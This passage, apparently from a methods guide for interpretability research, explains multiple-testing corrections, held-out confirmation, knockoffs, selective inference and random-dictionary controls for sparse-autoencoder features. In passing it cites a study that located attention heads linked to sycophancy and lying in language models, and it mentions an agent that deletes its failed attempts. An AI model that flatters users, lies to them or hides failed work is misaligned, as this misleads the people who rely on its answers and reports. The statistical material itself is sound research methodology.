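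Shuffling across all 192 heads also assumes that heads in different layers are interchangeable. Three of the four heads are in the same layer, so the match could arise because that layer tends to score highly on both measurements. To address this problem, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) shuffled heads only within their own layers when it compared the heads most important for sycophancy with those most important for lying. Each layer therefore kept the same number of important heads. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads, out of 208, were the same for both behaviours. In all eight models tested this way, the overlap was larger than in any of 10,000 shuffles.

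## What to do when the search cannot be repeated

Sometimes a researcher can't repeat her search. Each run may take too long, for example if every candidate needs a day of training. She may have chosen by eye, looking through plots until one seemed to show a circle, and she can't apply the same judgement to 199 shuffled sets of plots. Or the record of the search may be lost, because several people took part or an agent deleted its failed attempts.

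A researcher who cannot repeat the search can still apply a correction such as Bonferroni's if she has a complete list of its p-values. If she knows exactly what rule determined which results she saw, she may be able to correct for that rule. If she has neither the list nor the rule, she needs data that was not used in the search.

### Testing one candidate on held-out data

In held-out confirmation, the researcher splits her data in two, searches the first part however she likes, and tests only the winning candidate on the second. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) state in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* that the choice must depend only on the first part and that the two parts must be independent. An ordinary test on the second part then has its usual error rate. She doesn't need to know how many candidates she tried or why she preferred one, so the method also covers choices made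 by eye. Geneticists often work this way, using one group of people to find a promising stretch of DNA and another to confirm it.

It is easy to split data into parts that are not independent. In the earlier example, there are 20 unrelated statements, each in ten wordings. The statements' own effects have a standard deviation of 3, and the wordings add noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher puts five wordings of every statement in each part, any direction that happens to separate the statements in the first part will also separate them in the second. The correlation between the two chance scores, Biau's ρ, is 9/(9 + 1/5), or about 0.98, so about 98% of the upward bias from the search remains after the split. If she instead puts ten statements in each part, with all their wordings, ρ is zero.

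The researcher should split the data by whatever makes items alike. For word-level activations this is usually the document, because words in one text share a subject and a style. For sentences generated from templates, it is the template. Splitting by one of these doesn't remove dependence through another. For example, Qin and colleagues tested their axis on new domains, but the new role descriptions followed the same templates as the old ones.

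Splitting also reduces power, as Fithian and colleagues point out, because it leaves less data for both the search and the test. Suppose one of 29 independent layers has an effect of 3 standard errors in the full data, and so about 2.1 in each half. That layer ranks first in the first half about 54% of the time, and passes a one-sided test at 0.05 in the second half about 68% of the time. Splitting therefore finds the effect in about 37% of searches, compared with about 53% for a Bonferroni-corrected test on the full data. With 2,000 candidates, splitting finds it about 7% of the time and Bonferroni about 15%.

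Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, note that a researcher whose chosen candidates all pass has to stop, even though she could have tested more at no extra risk. She can recover some of the loss from splitting the data by using the first part to write an ordered list of candidates, then testing them in turn on the second part, each at 0.05, until one fails. A false positive can occur only if the first candidate on the list with no real effect passes, so the family-wise error rate is still at most 5%.

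### Using the held-out part only once

The guarantee disappears if her candidate fails and she picks another from the first part of the data and tests it on the same held-out data, because the held-out data then become part of the search. If she tests ten independent candidates this way and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The same problem can arise without a formal second test, for instance if she sees a near miss and changes the preprocessing.

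A researcher can enforce the rule in software. *CogEEGAgent* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analyses EEG recordings in response to plain-language requests. A language model matches each request to an analysis from a fixed catalogue, and ordinary code tries the permitted scalp regions and time windows on the discovery data. The language model then selects the best-scoring option. The code records this choice, along with digital fingerprints of the discovery results and the hidden data, before it opens the hidden data once. After that, the model can't retry, repair or choose again. But the lock doesn't check whether the analysis suits the question. In a separate test, the checks accepted all 40 requests in which Hou and colleagues had substituted the wrong analysis in an internally consistent way.

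### New inputs and new models

Held-out data support claims only about the kind of unit that was held out. In an early version of their study, Hou and colleagues confirmed three well-known brain responses on new trials from the same participants. As they acknowledge, this tested whether the effects hold for further trials from those people. They later used one group of participants to choose the region and window and another to test the effects. The three confirmation groups had 8, 10 and 19 people, and all three effects held up.

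In interpretability, inputs correspond to the trials of an experiment and models to its participants. A researcher who finds a truth direction in one network and confirms it on new sentences has learned something about that network, but the direction could still be an accident of one training run. For a claim about language models in general, her sample size is one, however many sentences she used.

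To test further models, a researcher has to reuse the procedure that found the direction, because the direction itself has no meaning in another network's coordinates. She might fix the relative depth, the fitting method and the score, then apply them unchanged to each new model. If the effect were absent and each model were equally likely to score above or below chance, five new models would all score above it with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. This calculation assumes that the models are independent, which models fine-tuned from the same base are not.

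### Correcting a list of p-values

If every candidate has a valid p-value, the researcher can correct for multiple testing without running anything again. Suppose she ran six expensive interventions, A to F, and kept all the results. The table shows the p-value each one needs under three correction rules, all at the 5% level.

| Intervention | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
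| A | 0.003 | 0.0083, pass | 0.0083, pass | 0.0083, pass |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0100, pass | 0.0167, pass |
| C | 0.028 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0125, fail | 0.0250, pass |
| D | 0.031 | 0.0083, fail | Not tested | 0.0333, pass |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083, fail | Not tested | 0.0417, fail |
| F | 0.600 | 0.0083, fail | Not tested | 0.0500, fail |

Without a correction, A to E would all pass.

*Bonferroni* compares every p-value with 0.05/6. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% whatever the correlations between the tests.

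*Holm* starts at the same threshold but relaxes it after each candidate that passes, to 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. To see why, suppose m₀ of the candidates have no real effect. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m₀ candidates are still on the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ has a p-value that low is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%. Holm passes every candidate that Bonferroni passes and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

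*Benjamini–Hochberg* controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the p-value at rank i with i × 0.05/6, finds the last rank that meets its threshold, and passes everything up to that rank. C therefore passes, although its p-value of 0.028 exceeds its own threshold. With a cutoff of 0.031, six tests without real effects would produce about 0.19 false positives on average (6 × 0.031). Four results pass that cutoff, so the estimated false share is 0.19/4, just under 5%. A cutoff of 0.045 would give 0.27/5, just over 5%.

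Benjamini–Hochberg finds more, but its guarantee is weaker. It covers the list as a whole, so if she writes up only the most surprising finding, the chance that it is false may be far above 5%. With Holm she can report any part of the list and keep the guarantee. The false discovery rate also depends on what else is in the family. If she added 14 targets that were certain to pass, such as sentence length, E would rank 19th of 20 and pass, because its threshold would be 0.0475.

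The proof also requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version allows any dependence, but divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For six tests the divisor is 2.45, and only A would pass.

All these rules need the number of candidates, including those the researcher dropped. If that history is lost, she can still use the Bonferroni correction to calculate how many candidates she could have tested with the result remaining significant at the 0.05 level. For a p-value of 10⁻⁶, the limit is 50,000. For the correlation of 0.29 in the earlier example, with a p-value of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, it is about 1,600. If nobody can rule out a larger search, that correlation needs to be tested on new data.

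### Twelve thousand features in survey answers

Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, applied multiple testing to sparse-autoencoder features to study people's writing. In the experiment, 1,033 participants explained why a stranger might have joined a campaign against defunding the police. Each participant saw one of two versions of a tweet, in which the stranger had joined either before or after reading an article that supported the campaign. One version was meant to give the stranger "social cover" for joining. Carlson ran the answers through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features of a public autoencoder were active anywhere in each answer. This gave 12,005 usable features, and Carlson tested whether the version of the tweet changed how often each one appeared.

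Two features passed with the family-wise error rate held at 5%. Both respond to mentions of articles, and each was about 13 percentage points more common in the social-cover group. Carlson then allowed more errors by limiting the probability of *five or more* false positives to 5%. Eleven features passed, including one for prestigious authors or institutions and one for words expressing uncertainty. This guarantee allows up to four of the eleven to be false positives and doesn't identify which ones.

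Carlson set the thresholds by resampling, because Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence between features. In the strict analysis, Bonferroni would have passed the same two features. It requires a score of about 4.6 standard errors for 12,005 two-sided tests. The two discoveries scored 5.0 and 4.8, and the next feature scored 4.3.

The resampling guarantee holds for large samples, and this sample may not be large enough. The theorem requires (ln pn)⁵/n to approach zero as the data grow, where n is the number of answers and p the number of features. Here the ratio is about 1,100. Such conditions are often much stricter than necessary, so the thresholds may still be accurate, but the theorem can't establish that. Because the experimenters assigned the tweets at random, shuffling the assignments would give an independent check without running the language model again.

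Carlson suggests registering the choice of autoencoder in advance. The correction covers every feature in one dictionary, but not a search through several dictionaries for the one with the best results. Carlson did not register this analysis.

### Knockoffs

A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of a feature that serves as its control. Barber and Candès's *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced knockoffs for linear regression, and later work extended them to other models. Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without requiring a p-value for each feature, and the researcher can fit a single model.

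Shuffling each feature's values would be simpler, but would remove its correlation with other features. Suppose feature A tracks sentiment, and feature B tends to be active on the same sentences but adds no information. A regression may give B some weight because B can serve as a proxy for A. A shuffled copy of B can't serve as a proxy, so B would look better than its control. A knockoff of B keeps B's correlation with A, so it can serve as a proxy for A equally well.

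Knockoffs have to meet two conditions:

1. If we swap any set of features with their knockoffs, the joint distribution of all the columns stays the same.
2. Given the real features, the knockoffs carry no information about the labels. This holds if the researcher generates them without using the labels.

She fits one model to the features and knockoffs together and computes W for each feature, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a feature adds nothing to the others, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The method selects every feature with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

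(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target false discovery rate. Because of the added 1, a target of 0.1 requires at least ten discoveries. The method is therefore no use for confirming two or three features at that rate.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept 512 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, those with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. This filter ignored the sentiment labels, so it doesn't favour features that match the labels by chance. At a target rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 features with W of at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had W of −0.158 or lower.

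Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs with a Gaussian formula. If X holds the features, Σ is their covariance matrix and S is a diagonal matrix that sets how far each knockoff differs from its original, the knockoffs are

X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + Gaussian noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S.

This matches the covariances, which is enough for the first condition if the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Sparse-autoencoder features are far from Gaussian, because in a standard autoencoder they are never negative and most are zero most of the time. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active only 5% of the time, but its knockoff is almost never exactly zero because it includes continuous noise. A useless feature may therefore not beat its knockoff exactly half the time, so the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in the abstract,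 but claims a guarantee with no assumption of normality in the list of contributions.

Even with perfect knockoffs, the method bounds only the expected share of false positives among the discoveries, averaged over many repetitions. It therefore does not support the statement Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". A procedure that returned only true features nine times in ten, and only false ones the tenth time, would also have a false discovery rate of 10%. Carlson's guarantee instead limits the probability of exceeding a set number of errors. The knockoffs are also random, and Enkhbayar reports one draw, so another draw might select a somewhat different set of features.

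Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no sentiment information. But the method can miss real features, and it tests whether a feature adds anything beyond the others, so two features that carry the same information may both fail.

The supporting figures are weaker than they look. The average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average magnitude of W among the rest, which Enkhbayar compares with a usual standard of 2 to 3. Selecting the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier reached 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences used to fit it, with 512 features and 512 knockoffs as predictors. A least-squares classifier with that many predictors would reach about 72% on random labels, although the penalty in Enkhbayar's model would lower this. Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative W as misleading, but useless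 features produce negative values by chance, and the method uses those values to measure noise.

### Correcting for the rule that selected a result

Suppose a tool displays only results that lie more than one standard error from zero. A researcher who sees one of these results may not know how many others the tool hid, but she knows the rule. *Conditional selective inference* compares her result only with chance results that also pass the rule.

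Fithian and colleagues work through this case. Let Y be a score with a standard normal distribution when there is no effect. The rule |Y| > 1 displays 31.7% of such scores. The usual test calls a score significant if |Y| > 1.96, which happens for 5% of all null scores, and the tool displays every one of these. Among the null scores on display, the share that looks significant is therefore 0.05/0.317, or about 16%. To bring it down to 5%, the cutoff c has to satisfy

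P(|Y| > c) = 0.05 × 0.317 = 0.0159,

which gives c = 2.41. A score of 2.2, with an ordinary p-value of 0.028, has a conditional p-value of 0.028/0.317, or about 0.09.

The researcher can use this correction without knowing how many results were hidden, but it controls the error rate only among the null results that are shown. If 20 null results are shown, about one will still pass by chance, so she must also correct for the number of results she tests.

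The same idea can improve held-out confirmation. Suppose each half of the data gives a score with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher goes on to the second half only if the first score exceeds 1. Ordinary splitting then ignores the first score and requires the second to exceed 1.645. *Data carving* also uses the information left in the first score, since the selection rule used only the fact that it exceeded 1. Here she can require the sum of the two scores to exceed about 3.35, which happens 5% of the time by chance once the first score has passed 1. If the true effect is 2 in each half, carving detects it in about 77% of the cases that reach the second half, against 64% for splitting. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) also finds, in a similar example, that carving rejects the null hypothesis more often than splitting at the same error rate.

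This approach requires an exact description of the selection rule. Statisticians have derived such descriptions for some automatic procedures, such as the *lasso*, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) proposes a method for selection events that are hard to describe analytically. It approximates the distribution of the data after selection, but to learn that distribution, a researcher needs a selection procedure she can run on simulated data. The method could therefore help when the rule is complicated, but not when she has forgotten the rule or made the choice by eye.

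Goeman and Solari question whether conditioning is worthwhile. If a conditional method has an error rate of at most 5% for every possible selection, its error rate averaged over selections is also at most 5%, so it is already a valid unconditional method. The researcher may be able to improve it by letting it reject hypotheses outside the selection or use the information that conditioning threw away. Therefore, for any such conditional method, some unconditional method rejects at least as much. In the carving example, if there had only ever been one candidate, the researcher could have tested the sum without conditioning, using a cutoff of 2.33, and would have detected the effect 88% of the time.

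Goeman and Solari show that a better method exists, but not always how to build it, and standard corrections don't beat conditional ones on every dataset. Their argument also matters less to a researcher who can't list the candidate hypotheses. They recognise that when someone chooses freely after looking at half the data, the full set of hypotheses is unknown.

The case against conditioning is strong for the winner of a known search. One conditional test divides the smallest p-value by the second smallest and requires the ratio to be 0.05 or less. Suppose the best of 29 independent layers has p = 0.0010 and the next has p = 0.0012. The ratio is 0.83, so the best layer fails the conditional test, even though its p-value is below the threshold of about 0.0018 for the best of 29. A second strong layer therefore makes it harder for the first to pass, which is a serious drawback when real signals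 usually appear in several layers.

Goeman and Solari simulated 100 hypotheses, with zero to ten real effects among them. The conditional test lost power as the number of effects grew. An unconditional test of the winner rejected it more often than the conditional test did in every setting, and Benjamini–Hochberg rejected the most hypotheses on average.

### Five policies on the same recordings

Hou and colleagues compared several of these approaches on the same EEG recordings from 20 people. They examined two brain responses, with 9 candidate combinations of scalp region and time window for one and 12 for the other. To measure false positives, they shuffled the trial labels. To measure power, they added artificial effects of three sizes (in standard deviations) at varying candidates. Under the held-out policy, they chose a candidate using half the trials and tested it once on the rest.

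| Measure | One candidate fixed in advance | Lowest p-value, uncorrected | Bonferroni | Maximum statistic | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 5.0% | 16.5% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Power, effect 0.35 | 20.6% | 56.9% | 23.9% | 36.1% | 20.8% |
| Power, effect 0.65 | 47.2% | 95.2% | 82.2% | 89.9% | 67.9% |
| Power, effect 1.0 | 67.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 95.2% |

The uncorrected search gave 11.8% false positives with 9 candidates and 21.2% with 12. Independent candidates would have given 37% and 46%, so the candidates overlapped heavily. This overlap also explains why the false positive rate fell to 2.0% with the Bonferroni correction. Fixing one candidate in advance avoided inflating the false positive rate but often meant testing the wrong one.

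Hou and colleagues prefer the maximum statistic when the whole search can be trusted and replayed, and held-out confirmation when it can't. Their results also cover the case where a researcher trusts her count of candidates but lacks the resources to replay the search. Bonferroni correction, which uses that count, had a higher detection rate than held-out confirmation at all three effect sizes, by about 14 percentage points at the middle one, and produced fewer false positives.

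## Controls for features found by sparse autoencoders and other learned decompositions

Most of the candidates so far, such as layers, heads and principal components, came from the network itself or from a fixed formula. With a sparse autoencoder, the candidates are already the product of a search. Suppose a researcher compares court documents with other texts and reports that one feature, out of a dictionary of 24,576, represents legal obligations. Three searches lie behind her claim:

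1. Training adjusts the dictionary until its features reconstruct the network's activations well.
2. She scans the dictionary for the feature whose activity best separates court documents from other texts.
3. She, or a language model, reads the texts that activate this feature and picks the label that fits them best.

Multiple-testing corrections, knockoffs and the shuffling of answers in the search through 32,000 features all address the second search, in a dictionary that someone has already trained. They can't show whether training the dictionary helped, or whether the label would fit an arbitrary feature just as well. Those questions need other controls:

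| Question | Control |
|---|---|
| Did training the dictionary help? | Rotated neurons, or a dictionary with random parts, on the same network |
| Did training the network matter? | A dictionary trained on a randomly initialised copy |
| Does the feature beat what a scan finds anyway? | The best feature from random dictionaries, under the same scan |
| Is the label specific to the feature? | Labels for control features, written in the same way |

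### Rotated neurons

The first of these controls is older than sparse autoencoders. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues matched the units of vision networks to concepts by comparing the image regions that activated each unit with regions that people had labelled. They then rotated a layer's activations at random and searched the same list of concepts for each rotated unit's best match. Far fewer units matched a concept after the rotation, so the original matches weren't just a product of searching a long list.

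A researcher can test a dictionary similarly by applying the same rotation to all its feature directions. This keeps the angles between features but breaks their alignment with the activations. She would then have to reset each feature's activation threshold, because the activations may hardly vary along the rotated directions.

A researcher also has to randomise the half of the autoencoder that her score depends on. The *encoder* computes how active each feature is, and the *decoder* holds the direction that each active feature adds to the reconstruction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited benchmarks with several degraded dictionaries, including one made by shuffling the decoder directions among the features. That control suits a score based on reconstruction or editing, but not one based on a probe, which reads only the encoder's output and so would score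 exactly the same after the shuffle.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They trained autoencoders on five versions of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
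- a copy with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained input and output embeddings
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the input embedding every time a word appeared

Each dictionary was 64 times as wide as the activations, with 32 features active at a time. For each of 100 features per dictionary, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the feature most. The experimenters then marked words in other texts and asked the model to judge, from the description alone, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. They scored these judgements by the area under the ROC curve.

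In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with fresh noise stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. The result held when Heap and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with ten times as much training data or different dictionary sizes.

The noise version helps explain why the random transformers scored so well. In these models, as in the random BERT, each word still has a fixed input vector, so an autoencoder can devote a feature to it. Several of the features the paper displays from random models respond to one word, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers", and a language model can easily describe such features. With fresh noise, a word has no consistent vector from which the autoencoder could learn such a feature.

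The same paper gives a short argument for why random layers preserve this structure. Suppose the activations are x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse list of underlying features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + new noise.

The layer changes only the directions and leaves the sparse list z the same, so an autoencoder may be able to recover z after the layer as well as before it. Random layers may also add sparsity. In a toy experiment, researchers passed structured data and plain Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. The inputs differed greatly, but the outputs could be reconstructed almost equally sparsely.

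A second measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activity over words, which is low if the feature responds to one word and high if it responds to many. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and stayed low in the random ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, some high-entropy features of the trained version still received accurate descriptions, whereas in the random versions descriptions became less accurate as entropy rose. A researcher who claims to have found an abstract feature should therefore compare its interpretability score with those of random-network features that respond to a similar range of words.

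### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

A random transformer can't show whether the dictionary learned anything, because the autoencoder itself is still fully trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the dictionary in three ways:

- *Frozen decoder*: the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
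- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- *Frozen encoder*: the directions that determine when each feature is active stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on one layer of Llama-3-8B and two layers of Gemma-2-2B, where each dictionary had 73,728 features. The following results are averages over three random seeds for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active at a time. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five features that differ most between positive and negative examples. "Causal editing" tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

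| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They also had a language model write labels for 200 features of each dictionary, and scored each label by how accurately it predicted which texts activate the feature. The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88 and the fully trained dictionary 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

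According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline does well on every measure. The frozen decoder scores far lower than the trained autoencoders on causal editing, and in the one-feature probe the soft-frozen decoder's margin over guessing is more than a quarter smaller than the trained dictionary's. Choosing the best baseline separately for each measure is itself a search, and here it favours the baselines.

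Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the fully trained dictionaries scored higher than the frozen variants, using 30 comparisons for each measure (five frozen variants, two architectures and three layers). The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds per dictionary, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries perform equally well.

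### Why a random baseline might score well

A random baseline might score well for at least three reasons. Training the dictionary may add little, the measure may not be sensitive enough to detect what training adds, or the input may already contain the structure that raises the score.

The causal editing score provides direct evidence that some measures are insensitive. It is the average of two parts, one for whether the intended fact changed and one for whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen decoders explained none of the variance and its probe performed at chance, which suggests that its features were never active. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. The soft-frozen score of 0.521 is therefore close to the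 trained score mainly because the usable range is so narrow. The measure is more informative at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained score is 0.720.

Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. Heap and colleagues trained very small dictionaries on Pythia-1B that were only twice as wide as the activations and had four features active at a time. These dictionaries were clearly worse at reconstruction than the full-sized ones, but their interpretability scores were similar.

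Chanin measured the noise in the standard benchmark scores by evaluating one fixed dictionary five times with different random seeds. For one-feature probing on five datasets, two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. In the table, the frozen encoder's gap of 0.083 exceeds this threshold, but the frozen decoder's gap of 0.029 does not. A newer version of the probe with 113 datasets can detect differences of about 0.004, so it would be better for comparing trained and frozen dictionaries. With 500 features removed at a time, scores on two other standard measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, got worse as the dictionary trained, so a random baseline could beat a trained dictionary on them without showing anything about the dictionary.

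These problems also affect the choice between types of autoencoder. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. On several measures, including one-feature probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed, so the ranking from a single run would mostly be noise.

Trained sparse autoencoders do beat some simpler baselines. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that every autoencoder they tested did significantly better than probes on raw activation dimensions, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The frozen encoder scored close to that, at 0.638, so most of the advantage over raw activation dimensions disappears when the directions that determine what a feature responds to are random. The frozen decoder is a weaker test here because its encoder is still trained, and the probe reads that encoder's output.

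The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the best of 73,728 completely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen directions have almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary concept, but a feature could be useful for probing or editing at a much lower cosine.

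In the paper's own test of the limit, raising the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. With the same kind of random start and no movement, the figures were 0.430 and 0.562. Much of the soft-frozen score therefore comes from what the decoder learned within the limit.

Another reply attributes part of the random-transformer results to the pipeline that generates and scores descriptions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but explained them partly this way. The report is second-hand, but the results for tiny dictionaries fit the explanation. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks.

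Experiments with known features give some support to the first explanation, that dictionaries learn less than their scores imply. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered three features.

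Real activations may differ from this simulation, in which features are active independently of one another. But the result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having found the right features. In real networks, trained dictionaries still do better than the controls on reconstruction in every comparison and on probing in most. The evidence so far therefore points more to insensitive measures and structure in the input than to dictionaries that learn nothing.

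### A fair control for one chosen feature

All these experiments compare averages over whole dictionaries. A researcher defending a single feature chose it as the best of thousands, so she should compare it with the *best* feature from each random dictionary.

We can estimate how high chance alone would take her score. Suppose she scans 24,576 features, a dictionary 32 times as wide as GPT-2 small's activations, over 1,000 texts and keeps the largest absolute correlation. Since the sign can go either way, K is 49,152 in the earlier formula, and the largest score should average about

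4.65 − 0.40 ≈ 4.24 standard errors.

The standard error is 1/√999, or 0.032, so the largest correlation expected by chance is about 0.13. A feature would need a correlation of about 0.15 to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at 0.05.

This estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for rare features and rare targets. Suppose the target is a mention of chess, which occurs in 10 of the 1,000 texts, and every feature is also active in 10. About two of the 24,576 features would share three texts with the target by chance, which gives a correlation of 0.29. The ordinary formula would give this correlation a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. If half the texts were about chess, however, a binary feature active in 10 texts could never exceed a correlation of about 0.10. The control features therefore have to be active as often as the real ones.

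A suitable procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the texts, the target, the score and any filter, such as dropping features that are active in fewer than five texts.
2. Draw a random direction for each feature in the trained dictionary, and set its threshold so that it is active in the same share of texts.
3. Check that the average number of features active per word is also about the same, and adjust the thresholds if it isn't.
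4. Run the same scan and record the best score.
5. Repeat with new random dictionaries and compute the p-value from these maxima, as for any repeated search.

Chanin included a simpler version among the degraded dictionaries, with random weights and a threshold tuned to match the average number of active features. This version does not match features individually, which matters when taking a maximum because the rarest features can behave very differently from the rest.

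Random encoders need no training, so a researcher can generate hundreds of them. Retraining takes much longer. Each dictionary in the frozen-part experiments took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so training 19 frozen dictionaries, the fewest that allow a p-value of 0.05, would take about 228 hours.

She also has to decide how to draw the random directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that, for frozen encoders in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, drawing them with the covariance of the activations gave a weaker baseline than drawing them uniformly (0.609 against 0.638 for one-feature probing), although it looks like the closer match. She should therefore name the type of random dictionary in advance, or report both.

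Comparing against a random dictionary differs from shuffling the labels, because a random direction in a trained network can still carry real information about the target. Suppose two kinds of text differ by two standard deviations along one direction in a 768-dimensional space, and the activations otherwise vary equally in all directions. Suppose also that a feature's activity is the activation's position along the feature's direction, with no threshold. A feature that pointed exactly along the difference would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the target. The best of 24,576 features would average 0.13 with shuffled labels, but the best feature in a random dictionary of that size would average about 0.20, because some random directions lie slightly closer to the real difference. A feature with a correlation of 0.17 would therefore beat the shuffled-label average but fall short of the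 best feature in a typical random dictionary. A researcher who found such a feature could claim that the network encodes the difference, but not that training the dictionary helped her find it.

### What the scan's score measures

Researchers usually find a feature by looking for activity associated with a behaviour, then intervene on the feature to try to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that even a perfectly measured association doesn't generally determine the intervention's effect.

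They define an intervention's *attribution* as its effect to first order,

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H),

where H is the network's activations on a prompt, Δ is the change that the intervention makes and ∇F is the gradient of the output, such as the log-probability of an answer. The proof adds to F a second function that is zero on every activation that natural prompts produce and changes only along directions in which those activations never differ. Correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients stay exactly the same, since they depend only on natural activations and outputs. But if the average edit has a component along one of the unused directions, its attribution can take any value, including one with the opposite sign.

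In the experiments, prompts were grouped by task, answer and length. Each group had at most 11 prompts, so its activations varied along at most ten independent directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. A larger sample would cover more directions but could still miss the relevant one.

Guo and colleagues tested four pairs of models and autoencoders on tasks such as factual recall and arithmetic. For features that passed a statistical test of importance, the attribution was typically only 3% to 5% of what a linear probe implied. When removing a single feature had an effect, gradients predicted the direction of that effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored low partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. It read only the last word of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for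 features that were active only on earlier words.

The difference also affects which feature a researcher would choose. In 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, attribution ranked the feature with the strongest steering effect first, compared with 3 for the importance test and 1 for the size of the probe coefficient. These comparisons were descriptive. Attribution also became unreliable for large edits. At five times a feature's maximum natural activity, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

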